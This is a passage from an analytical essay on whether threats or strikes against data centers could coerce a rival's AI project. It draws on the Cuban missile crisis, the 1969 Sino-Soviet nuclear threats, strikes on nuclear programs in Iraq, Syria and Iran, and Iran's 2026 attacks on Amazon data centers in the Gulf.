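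The incidents of 27 October involved all three sources of chance that Pauly and McDermott identify. The stray U-2 was an accident, and the generals who shot down the other plane acted outside Moscow's control. Savitsky was also beyond Moscow's reach, and he briefly lost control of himself.

Pauly and McDermott compare such incidents to falls onto a ledge partway down a cliff. The climber may be hurt but can still decide whether to go further down or climb back up. The loss of the U-2 put Kennedy in that position. A serious incident had already happened, so the remaining risk depended mostly on how he and Khrushchev would respond.

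Psychological research suggests that Kennedy and Khrushchev could have responded by taking more risks or by becoming more cautious. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them pessimistic and cautious. Pauly and McDermott also expect an attack to create a desire for revenge, which a cost-benefit calculation would leave out. They cite the destruction of the battleship *Maine* in 1898, which so angered Congress that the United States went to war with Spain after two presidents had tried to avoid it. Kennedy and Khrushchev seem to have been more frightened than angry on 27 October. An attack on a data center on a country's own territory, especially one that killed people, might produce more anger than fear.

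Leaders commonly tend to overestimate their control over events and to think an adversary is more unified than it is, and both biases make the danger harder to see. Kennedy's advisers made the second mistake when they assumed Moscow had decided to shoot down the U-2. This bias is a problem for Schelling's theory, because a government that reads every accident as a deliberate move will not feel that both sides are losing control.

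Joshua Rovner presses this objection in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Pauly and McDermott's article. He argues that a leader who relies on chance shows that he is unwilling to make a clear threat, and that it is hard to find targets who took such threats seriously. He adds that leaders' special fear of nuclear weapons has kept crises from escalating. Brinkmanship might therefore be neither very useful nor very dangerous. Pauly and McDermott agree that psychology can weaken coercion but think the net effect is still unclear. They say the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle the question, because there are only about twenty nuclear crises to study.

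The participants in the Cuban crisis disagreed about the risk even afterward. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought it had been small. One in three is far above the few percent that either side would accept in the earlier worked example. Kennedy may have included conventional war in his estimate, or he may have believed he could still stop if events got worse.

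### What an attack on a data center would lack

Most of the uncontrolled risk in 1962 came from military forces that stayed on alert and close together for days. An attack on a data center would not create those conditions by itself.

| Source of risk | October 1962 | After an attack on a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces on alert | Strategic Air Command at DEFCON 2, with armed bombers in the air | Only if a government orders an alert in response |
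| Forces in contact | Ships, submarines and aircraft met repeatedly around Cuba | Little after covert sabotage or one quick raid; more if forces gather afterward |
| Subordinates able to escalate | Antiaircraft crews, fighter pilots and a submarine captain | Air defense crews and cyber units, but they would not normally control nuclear weapons |
| Poor communication | Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy | Leaders could talk within minutes, but might not know who had attacked |
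| A short deadline | Missiles almost ready, and an American attack possible within days | Depends on the demand; training a model can take months |

An attacker could recreate some of the conditions of the Cuban missile crisis by raising its nuclear alert level or keeping ships and aircraft near the target country. But the alert and the deployments would then create most of the risk, and a country could use them to threaten a rival over an AI project without bombing a data center.

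Uncertainty about who attacked is a partial exception, since a government that blamed the wrong country could start a conflict even if no forces were in contact. In 1962 each government knew whose ships and missiles it was facing. McDermott (2026) adds that new weapons, including uses of AI, increase the time pressure on leaders and the risk of misperception. These effects could make a crisis over AI more dangerous than the slow pace of a training run suggests, especially if militaries used AI to interpret warnings.

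### Why Khrushchev gave way

Khrushchev began to retreat before the incidents of 27 October. Notes from a Soviet leadership meeting on 25 October show that he was already willing to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, and he hinted at this bargain in his letter to Kennedy the next day. The U-2 incidents therefore cannot have caused his decision, but they may have hurried it. In his message of 28 October, which Moscow broadcast by radio to save time, he complained that Soviet forces could have mistaken the U-2 over Siberia for a nuclear bomber. He had noticed the danger of an accidental war, even if the complaint also helped him justify retreating.

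Khrushchev may have been at least as afraid of a deliberate American attack. The United States was preparing to bomb and invade Cuba, and Soviet forces had no realistic hope of holding the island. The Soviet submarine commanders' draft report, published by the National Security Archive, describes American antisubmarine forces as "a hundred times stronger than ours". If Khrushchev gave up the missiles because he expected to lose them anyway, the crisis was closer to a case of denial than of brinkmanship.

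The United States also had about 5,000 strategic nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's 300, as Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, later counted them. Matthew Kroenig's 2013 study of 20 crises between nuclear powers found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. But the recordings of Kennedy's meetings give little sign that the American lead reassured him. Even a few Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached much the same conclusion about the Americans in 1985, although he thought that inferiority did affect Soviet leaders.

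Kennedy also made a concession. On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Dobrynin's declassified cable records the offer. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev had told his colleagues they had to retreat before Dobrynin's report arrived. The trade probably made the decision to retreat easier without causing it. The offer suggests that Kennedy was frightened too, because he made it despite his military advantages. Downes and Glaser conclude that both states achieved some success.

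The most plausible reading is that Khrushchev would have had to remove the missiles eventually because he could not protect them, and that fear of losing control made both leaders settle quickly. Shared risk therefore explains only part of the outcome, even in the case that best fits Schelling's theory.

A government defending data centers at home would be in a stronger position than Khrushchev was in Cuba. Its forces would be nearby, and it would probably value the data centers more than he valued a base thousands of miles away. Its compliance would also be harder to verify than the removal of the Soviet missiles, which American planes could photograph as ships carried them away.

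### How often nuclear threats compel

In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons generally help states compel others. They used a record of 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

States with nuclear weapons succeeded in ten of their threats, or 20%, while states without them succeeded in 32%. Against targets that had no nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states succeeded only 16% of the time. Adjusting for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors gave predicted success rates of 29% for nuclear-armed challengers and 41% for others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nuclear-armed states were also no more inclined to run risks, making some show of force in 78%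 of their threats, compared with 74% for other states.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that only 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. This is evidence against the objection that nuclear-armed states pick harder fights, which would hide the advantage their weapons give them. Kyle Beardsley, a reviewer in H-Diplo's *ISSF Roundtable XI-15*, argued that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so the two groups may differ in ways that the adjustments miss. He also questioned how Sechser and Fuhrmann decide which state is the challenger, using Cuba as an example. They treat Kennedy as the challenger because he demanded a change, but Khrushchev could equally be said to have started the crisis by sending the missiles.

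A more serious limitation for judging brinkmanship is that most of these threats did not involve nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge this, and say that among the ten successes, only those in the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Cuban crisis involved even an implied nuclear threat. The low success rate is therefore better evidence about the effect of owning nuclear weapons than about the effect of using them to create risk. Their *Brinkmanship Busts* (2017) is more relevant because it examines nine crises in which states openly brandished nuclear weapons and still failed to get what they wanted.

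Downes and Glaser found ten cases since 1945 in which a state combined a demand for change with an explicit or implicit nuclear threat, and three of those threats plausibly succeeded. One failure was President Richard Nixon's secret nuclear alert of October 1969, which he hoped would persuade Moscow to press North Vietnam to end the war. Nixon wanted to seem capable of anything, but the North Vietnamese concluded that he was bluffing, and Soviet leaders could not tell what he wanted them to do. An unexplained attack on a data center could also fail because the target cannot tell what the attacker wants.

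In the published version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser argue that simple success rates are misleading. As in Powell's model, states that expect to lose a contest of nerves usually avoid it, so those that enter one tend to be well matched, and what they learn about each other during the crisis decides the outcome. The balance of forces should matter more when a nuclear threat takes the target by surprise. An open policy of attacking dangerous AI projects would give a weakly committed government time to back out before a crisis. Any government that pressed on would probably have strong reasons to, and would therefore be harder to frighten.

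The three plausible successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban crisis and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Japan had no nuclear weapons, so only the last two are evidence about coercing a state that could retaliate in kind.

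## Threats and strikes against nuclear programs, 1969 to 2026

In 1969 the Soviet Union let foreign governments know it was considering an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first atomic bomb five years earlier, so this is the closest precedent for threatening the strategic technology of a nuclear-armed rival. Moscow never carried out the attack. Israel and the United States have since bombed nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese data center would be as exposed as the sites in those three countries, but the country attacked could retaliate far harder than even China could have in 1969.

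### The border war and the Soviet threats

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, Gerson (2010) concludes that China's leader, Mao Zedong, meant the ambush as a single limited blow to deter Soviet bullying. Soviet leaders took it as a sign that China had become aggressive and reckless. On 15 March the two sides fought on the island for nine hours, with about 2,000 Chinese soldiers facing at least 50 Soviet tanks and armored vehicles. The Soviet Union then kept its nuclear missile forces in the Far East on alert until 20 March.

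Moscow wanted China to negotiate over the border and sent formal proposals in March and April, while Soviet radio stations broadcast warnings in Mandarin about the power of Soviet nuclear rockets. When Western newspapers reported these as nuclear threats, Moscow denied making any. China was unmoved. A Chinese telephone operator called the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him to Mao. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told Mao that the Soviets were making "an empty show of strength". In May China offered to talk if Moscow first admitted that the nineteenth-century border treaties were unequal, a condition Moscow had rejected in 1964.

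Over the summer the threats became more specific. Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia in June and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, where China had important nuclear sites. Five days later, over lunch in Washington, Boris Davydov of the Soviet embassy asked William Stearman of the State Department what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

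Declassified documents collected by Burr (2001) show that American officials disagreed about how seriously to take the question. The State Department treated it as a curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet strike below 50 percent. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, noted on a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Burr leaves open whether Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, was helping to intimidate China or finding out how Washington would react to a real plan.

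On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking other communist governments about an attack of this kind. Chinese leaders heard the news within a day. They told people in the big cities to dig air-raid shelters, planned to move important industries out of those cities and mobilized the border provinces. In early September Kosygin went to Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral and asked, through the Vietnamese, to meet the Chinese. This time the Chinese agreed. Their answer reached Kosygin when he was already on his way home, so he rerouted his plane and met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September.

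### A nuclear alert that came after the concession

At the airport Zhou tried to persuade Kosygin that an attack would be unnecessary and unwise. China's nuclear forces were small, he said, and its leaders were busy with the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. But if the Soviet Union bombed its nuclear bases, he warned, China would consider itself at war and "fight to the bitter end". Kosygin replied that Moscow did not want a war.

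When Chinese leaders went over the minutes of the talks with Kosygin, they noticed that he had never ruled out a nuclear strike. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet rockets were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack and compared Kosygin's visit to Japanese diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

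China's leaders first expected the Soviet attack on 1 October, China's National Day. When nothing happened, they became more suspicious and decided the attack would come when the Soviet negotiators arrived later that month. On 14 October the party advised its central leaders to leave Beijing, and Mao went to Wuhan. On 18 October, without Mao's prior approval, Lin issued a set of orders that put China's nuclear missiles on alert, the only time Gerson records. Lin insisted that Mao personally approve any launch. His order included a type of missile that was not yet in service. The negotiators' plane landed without incident, and talks opened on 20 October.

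This crisis involved several of the dangers Schelling had in mind: leaders misread each other, a subordinate acted on his own, and nuclear forces went on alert. But China had agreed to meet Kosygin more than a month before the alert, and Zhou had accepted formal negotiations by the end of September. The October panic therefore cannot explain either decision.

In Schelling's algebra, the Chinese leaders had come to believe that *a* was close to 1, and so that complying with the Soviet demand had made them no safer. Gerson thinks that China's reaction almost certainly went beyond anything Soviet leaders wanted or expected, which suggests that a government has little control over the fear it creates. A state that had just lost a data center might see an offer of talks the same way, particularly if it knew that its rival's AI project was still running.

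### How much the threat achieved

Gerson calls 1969 "a rare case of successful nuclear compellence". His evidence is mostly about timing. China had dismissed general threats in the spring and took few concrete steps to prepare for war until Helms spoke to the press. Two weeks later, it agreed to the meeting it had been avoiding. Gerson argues that the Soviet soundings were more convincing than the broadcasts because a government would be unlikely to discuss an attack with other governments unless it was serious. The CIA also concluded at the time that Soviet threats had led China to negotiate.

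Lüthi (2012), in *Restoring Chaos to History*, gives a less orderly account. He argues that none of the three governments had a worked-out policy, and that the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the institutions China needed to conduct one. Mao had ordered preparations for negotiations as early as 22 March, but a party congress and factional conflict interfered. On 7 September, just before China accepted Kosygin's request, Romania's prime minister passed on word that Nixon wanted better relations. According to Lüthi, Beijing agreed to see Kosygin in order "to whet the appetite of the Americans".

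These explanations overlap, because American friendship appealed to China largely out of fear of the Soviet Union. Until August, four Chinese marshals whom Mao had asked to study foreign policy recommended keeping an equal distance from both superpowers. After the news of the Soviet soundings, they advised using the United States against Moscow. By January 1970, Chinese and American diplomats were holding unusually cordial talks in Warsaw. So even if the threat made China negotiate, it also pushed China toward the Soviet Union's main rival. Lüthi adds that Washington's public silence made the war scare worse, because Mao and Zhou wrongly concluded that the Americans were supporting Moscow.

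China also had to give up little. It agreed to talk but kept its nuclear weapons and its territorial claims. The negotiations took decades to produce a final agreement, and the Hoover Institution judges that neither side gained anything meaningful compared with the position before the fighting. A reviewer in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) points out that states in a stronger bargaining position usually raise their demands, which should change what counts as a success. In 1969 the Soviet Union had an enormous military advantage but asked mainly for talks.

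Under Powell's formula for resolve, a target will accept less risk when less is demanded of it. In the earlier example, a target that would be left with nothing if it yielded accepted a risk of nearly 5%. If it only has to attend talks, and yielding still leaves it with 45 of the 50 it would gain by prevailing, it should yield once the risk passes about 0.5%. A threat just strong enough to bring China to the table would therefore have been about ten times too weak to make it give up something it valued as highly as a government might value superintelligence.

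Fear of a deliberate Soviet strike probably brought China to the airport talks, with American overtures making the decision easier. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a threat against strategic technology can open negotiations between nuclear powers. It is much weaker evidence that such a threat could make a rival abandon the technology, a step Moscow did not publicly demand.

### What held Moscow back

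By the CIA's estimate, China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers in 1969. A Soviet first strike might have destroyed them all. Mao had said that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power. China relied mainly on the threat of a "people's war", a long conventional and guerrilla conflict that would exhaust the attacker. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States, recalled that the Politburo was terrified that millions of Chinese might cross the border.

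Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered carrying out a nuclear strike. They may have given more thought to a conventional air raid, which the CIA considered their most attractive military option. But a raid could still have started a long war, and Moscow could not be sure of destroying every weapon China might use to retaliate. State Department analysts added that China could rebuild its arsenal. Burr documents a discussion among officials in which the specialists on the Soviet Union thought a surgical strike unlikely because it would not permanently remove the danger.

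The same three doubts would apply to an attack on an AI project. The developer may have copies of the model elsewhere, it can build another data center, and the victim could retaliate in ways that would harm it far less than nuclear war. The third may be the most useful lesson of 1969. China deterred the Soviet Union, if it needed deterring at all, mainly with a conventional threat, which was more believable than a nuclear one. An AI power could likewise respond to an attack on a data center by threatening the attacker's data centers, satellites or shipping instead of nuclear war.

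### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli fighter-bombers destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet loaded with fuel. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it. Iraq, which was fighting a major war with Iran, did not strike back at the time. Iranian aircraft had attacked the same site the year before. Israel hit one complex in a few minutes, had no further targets in Iraq, and timed the attack so that the reactor could not spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

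Israel destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, responded by starting a secret effort to enrich uranium that eventually employed thousands of people. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the raid had set off a covert weapons program where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that program.

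On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. American intelligence concluded that the building held a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Syria said it was an ordinary military site. Syria did not retaliate, and quickly cleared the ruins and put up another building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later found that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that hard in any case.

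Israel did not officially admit to attacking the al-Kibar reactor until 2018. Its leaders had expected that silence would spare President Bashar al-Assad a public humiliation and so relieve him of the need to respond. Israel wanted to destroy the reactor and tried to remove the risk of war, which is close to the opposite of brinkmanship, where both sides must see the danger. An attack on a large commercial data center would be harder to keep quiet, because thousands of customers would notice the outage and private satellites would photograph the damage.

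Neither raid was an attempt at coercion in any strict sense, because Israel did not offer Iraq or Syria a last-minute way to avoid the attack. Once each reactor was destroyed, there was nothing left for them to stop. The raids show that a preventive strike on an isolated site can go unanswered, but they do not show that such a strike will make the attacked state change its policy.

### Sabotage and war in Iran

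Covert sabotage drew an even more limited response when the computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Most experts attribute the worm, which became public in 2010, to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Iran at first played down the damage, then replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on Saudi Arabia's state oil company in 2012, which some analysts regard as a delayed reply. The sabotage carried little risk of war, but according to Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025), repeated attacks on Natanz were part of the reason Iran moved centrifuges there underground, where they were harder to destroy.

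Israel began bombing Iran openly on 13 June 2025. It destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and attacked nuclear scientists. But it had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, as CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* explains. The United States had such a bomb, and on 22 June it used 125 aircraft to attack Fordow, Natanz and a third site at Isfahan, according to the think tank CFR, and then stopped.

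Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve days of fighting. Its response to the United States was much milder. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, so nobody was killed. President Trump then announced a ceasefire, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The United States had attacked three nuclear sites and nothing else, and Iran chose a response that allowed both countries to stop.

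Estimates of the damage differed widely. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially judged that the strikes had delayed the program by "maybe a few months", while Trump claimed they had "obliterated" it. Albright and Faragasso used satellite images in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* and concluded that the attacks had set Iran back significantly. The attacks also made the program harder to monitor. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked. By November 2026, the inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

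On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and this time the fighting continued on and off for months. They again bombed nuclear facilities, including the entrances to the underground halls at Natanz. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes a think tank assessment from more than two months into the war, which found that the two countries had also killed important personnel and badly disrupted the work of turning enriched uranium into a weapon. Iran retaliated against other countries as well as its attackers, and its targets included data centers in the Gulf.

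In June the United States and Iran signed an initial deal to end the war. American officials read journalists the terms, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Attacks then resumed, and the two governments agreed to halt them again, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

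Iran still had considerable nuclear capability in August. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* cites an IAEA estimate, made just before the war, of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Most of it was in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which workers could move if they could reach them. Satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or rebuilt its centrifuge factories. They did show continued work after June 2025 on a deeply buried complex near Natanz that Trump had repeatedly threatened but not attacked. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought Iran could still produce a bomb in less than a year.

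A setback of a few months makes little difference to a nuclear program that has lasted decades, but it could erase the lead of a country that is only six months ahead in AI.

### Did the strikes on Iran coerce?

The 2026 war is a better test of coercion than Osirak or al-Kibar, because the United States made demands and gave Iran a way to meet them. In November, Trump said new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in negotiations (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). This satisfies one of Schelling's conditions, because the danger would fall if Iran complied.

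Iran had only partly changed its conduct. It had accepted a deal that would reduce its stock of enriched uranium, and it was still negotiating. Yet it had not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The absence of enrichment is weak evidence that Iran had changed its mind, because the attacks had wrecked the plants. The June deal also promised relief from sanctions, so threats cannot fully explain why Iran signed it.

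There is even less reason to credit a risk that nobody controlled. Iran had good reason to fear another round of bombing, but Trump could order or withhold it. The fighting was not going to turn quickly into nuclear war, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and its attackers had no need to use theirs. The most obvious danger came from outside the region. The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) noted that China and Russia were warning against renewed military action in November, but those warnings fell far short of a clash between great powers.

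### Two explanations for the limits

None of the attacks led to nuclear war. One possible reason is that the targets were separate from any forces the victim could use. Osirak was an unfinished reactor, so losing it did not weaken Iraq's defenses or force its leaders to decide whether to fire missiles before losing them. The other is that the victims could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The distinction between these reasons matters for AI because a commercial data center is separate from nuclear forces, but its owner's government may have thousands of warheads.

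| Case | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Were the targets separate from its usable forces? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1969 (threat only) | Perhaps, with a few missiles and bombers | No, a strike would have aimed at the weapons program itself | Evacuation and a nuclear alert, but also talks |
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Yes | No military reply at the time |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Yes | No military reply |
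| Iran, June 2025 | No | Partly, as Israel also hit missile stores and air bases | Twelve days of fighting |
| Iran, 2026 | No | Partly, as attacks also hit air defenses | Months of intermittent war |
| A data center in a nuclear-armed state | Yes | Mostly, if the attacker hits nothing else | No precedent among these cases |

The actual strikes cannot show which explanation is right about nuclear war, because both reasons for restraint were present in Iraq, Syria and Iran. None of these states had nuclear weapons, so their programs could not be mixed up with nuclear forces. In 1969 both reasons were missing, because the threatened state had nuclear weapons and its program was mixed up with its nuclear forces. A strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centers would hit a target separate from its nuclear forces, and none of these cases had that combination.

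The size of the conventional fighting is more informative. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, yet Iraq and Syria did not retaliate, while Iran fought back hard. One difference was the scope of the attacks. Israel bombed a single site in Iraq and another in Syria, but in June 2025 it struck Iranian missile stores and major air bases as well as nuclear sites, as CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* describes. The American raid that month hit only nuclear sites, and Iran made only a token reply to it while firing missiles at Israeli cities. This supports the view that separate targets help to keep a conflict small.

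These cases do not prove that the choice of target determined how each country responded. Iraq was too busy with another war to retaliate. Syria was weak and could pretend that little had happened. Iran had a large missile force and more to lose, and it had strong reasons not to provoke further American attacks, regardless of what the United States had bombed. The ability to retaliate with conventional weapons probably mattered as much as the choice of target.

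During the Chinese alert of October 1969, Mao and Lin feared a sudden attack that would kill the leadership in Beijing, and Lin ordered the army to disperse its tanks and aircraft. A threat to leaders and weapons creates pressure to act before they are lost. Losing a data center would not create that pressure unless the victim took it for the start of a larger attack.

*Threading the Needle* helps explain how separation could work even when the victim has nuclear weapons. It identifies four kinds of limit that keep a conventional operation from escalating: limits on its location, targets, size and duration. These limits make accidents and unauthorized launches less likely, and they let the victim see that its government and territory are not in danger. The attacker's nuclear forces then deter the victim from using its nuclear weapons over a limited loss. In this account, mutual deterrence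 restrains a nuclear-armed victim roughly as the lack of a bomb restrained Iraq. It is less reliable, because the victim could still use its weapons even though doing so would be unwise.

Of the two explanations, only separation fits a strike on a nuclear-armed AI power, since such a power could always retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American raid of June 2025 stayed small because it left Iran's forces alone and gave Iran room to choose a modest reply. A brief attack on a few commercial data centers would probably stay well below nuclear war for the same reason. It would also put little of the pressure Schelling described on the victim, and in Iraq and Iran damage alone delayed the programs while encouraging the target to hide or bury what it built next.

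By the same reasoning, a government that owns an AI project could make the threat of attack more frightening for both sides. It could run military systems in the same data centers as its most advanced models, or announce that it would treat an attack on those data centers as an attack on its armed forces. A raid would then be more like the strike that Moscow considered in 1969 than the one on Osirak. The attacker might not know that a data center ran military systems, because it is hard to tell from outside the building what the chips are used for.

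## Iranian attacks and threats against Gulf data centers in 2026

During the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Iran bombed commercial data centers in the Gulf several times. Most belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other businesses. Iran wanted to make the war more expensive for the United States and the Gulf states that host American forces, and later to discourage Washington from resuming its strikes. It was not trying to stop anyone from building an advanced AI.

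### The attacks

The first attack came on 1 March, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain, amid a much larger barrage against several Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

AWS at first told customers only that "objects" had struck one of its UAE sites and started a fire, 404 Media reported. The reported time was about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon in Dubai, so accounts that put the attack before dawn are probably wrong. The company later confirmed the drone strikes, which had damaged buildings and cut off power. Water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Around 60 cloud services went down. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, notes that banks and payment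 platforms were among the customers affected.

It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site or took credit for accidental damage. AWS said that a drone had struck close by, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. Iranian state media claimed that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had targeted the site for supporting American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

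Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire and blamed "Iranian aggression", according to Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. The next day the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center. It also claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai, which the UAE denied, according to Ground News. But the Modern War Institute says an attack damaged an Oracle site in Dubai at about this time. It remains uncertain whether the IRGC hit what it aimed at.

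The third round came in July, after a June agreement to end the war collapsed. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, a claim that nobody could independently verify that day, according to Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). Three days later the IRGC said it had destroyed the company's remaining building there, according to Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026). The IRGC had now claimed three times to have destroyed Amazon's operation in Bahrain, which is a reason to doubt at least the earlier claims.

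Some of the July damage was real, however. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, in Zallaq and Askar. The independent images were less sharp than those the IRGC had released, so they are better evidence that the sites were damaged than that they were destroyed.

### What Amazon could not restore

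AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centers separate enough that one zone can fail without stopping the others. The attacks overwhelmed this design, and the whole Bahrain region went offline in April after losing a second zone. An internal Amazon memo from that month described some zones in Bahrain and Dubai as "hard down" and gave no recovery date, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 April, Amazon said repairs would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

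On 15 September Amazon acknowledged that some of the loss was permanent. It could not restore data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones, and Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

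Most customers had already restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Tom's Hardware reported that by July so few depended on Bahrain that the missile attack had no visible effect on Amazon's services. A small number of drones and missiles could therefore disable a whole cloud region for more than six months, but most of the work moved elsewhere. A company training a frontier model would find it harder to move, because it would need a comparable number of advanced chips at another site. The head of one AWS partner firm said that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI is (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

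### The threats

Iran threatened far more than it attacked.

| Date | Threat | Reason or condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Strikes on American and Israeli banks and economic centers, with technology companies as possible later targets | A strike on Iran's Bank Sepah | A drone slightly damaged a building in Dubai's financial center two days later |
| 31 March | Attacks on 18 companies, most of them American | Continued assassinations of Iranians | Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain the next day |
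| April | An attack on Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi | Part of Iran's warnings during the war | Iran did not attack it |
| By 11 October | Attacks on cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region | A return to intense fighting | The condition had apparently not been met by 30 November |
| 30 November | Attacks on American data centers being built in the region | New American military action | Too recent to judge |

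The March threat followed a strike in Tehran that the Jerusalem Post reported had hit the data center of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. Iran's military command responded that the enemy had given it "free rein" to attack economic targets, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* (2026).

The list of 18 companies included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, the aircraft maker Boeing and the software firm Palantir. The IRGC told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces at once to save their lives. This warning came before the Oracle incident, though some accounts place it afterward. The attack on Amazon the day after the warning made the threat more believable.

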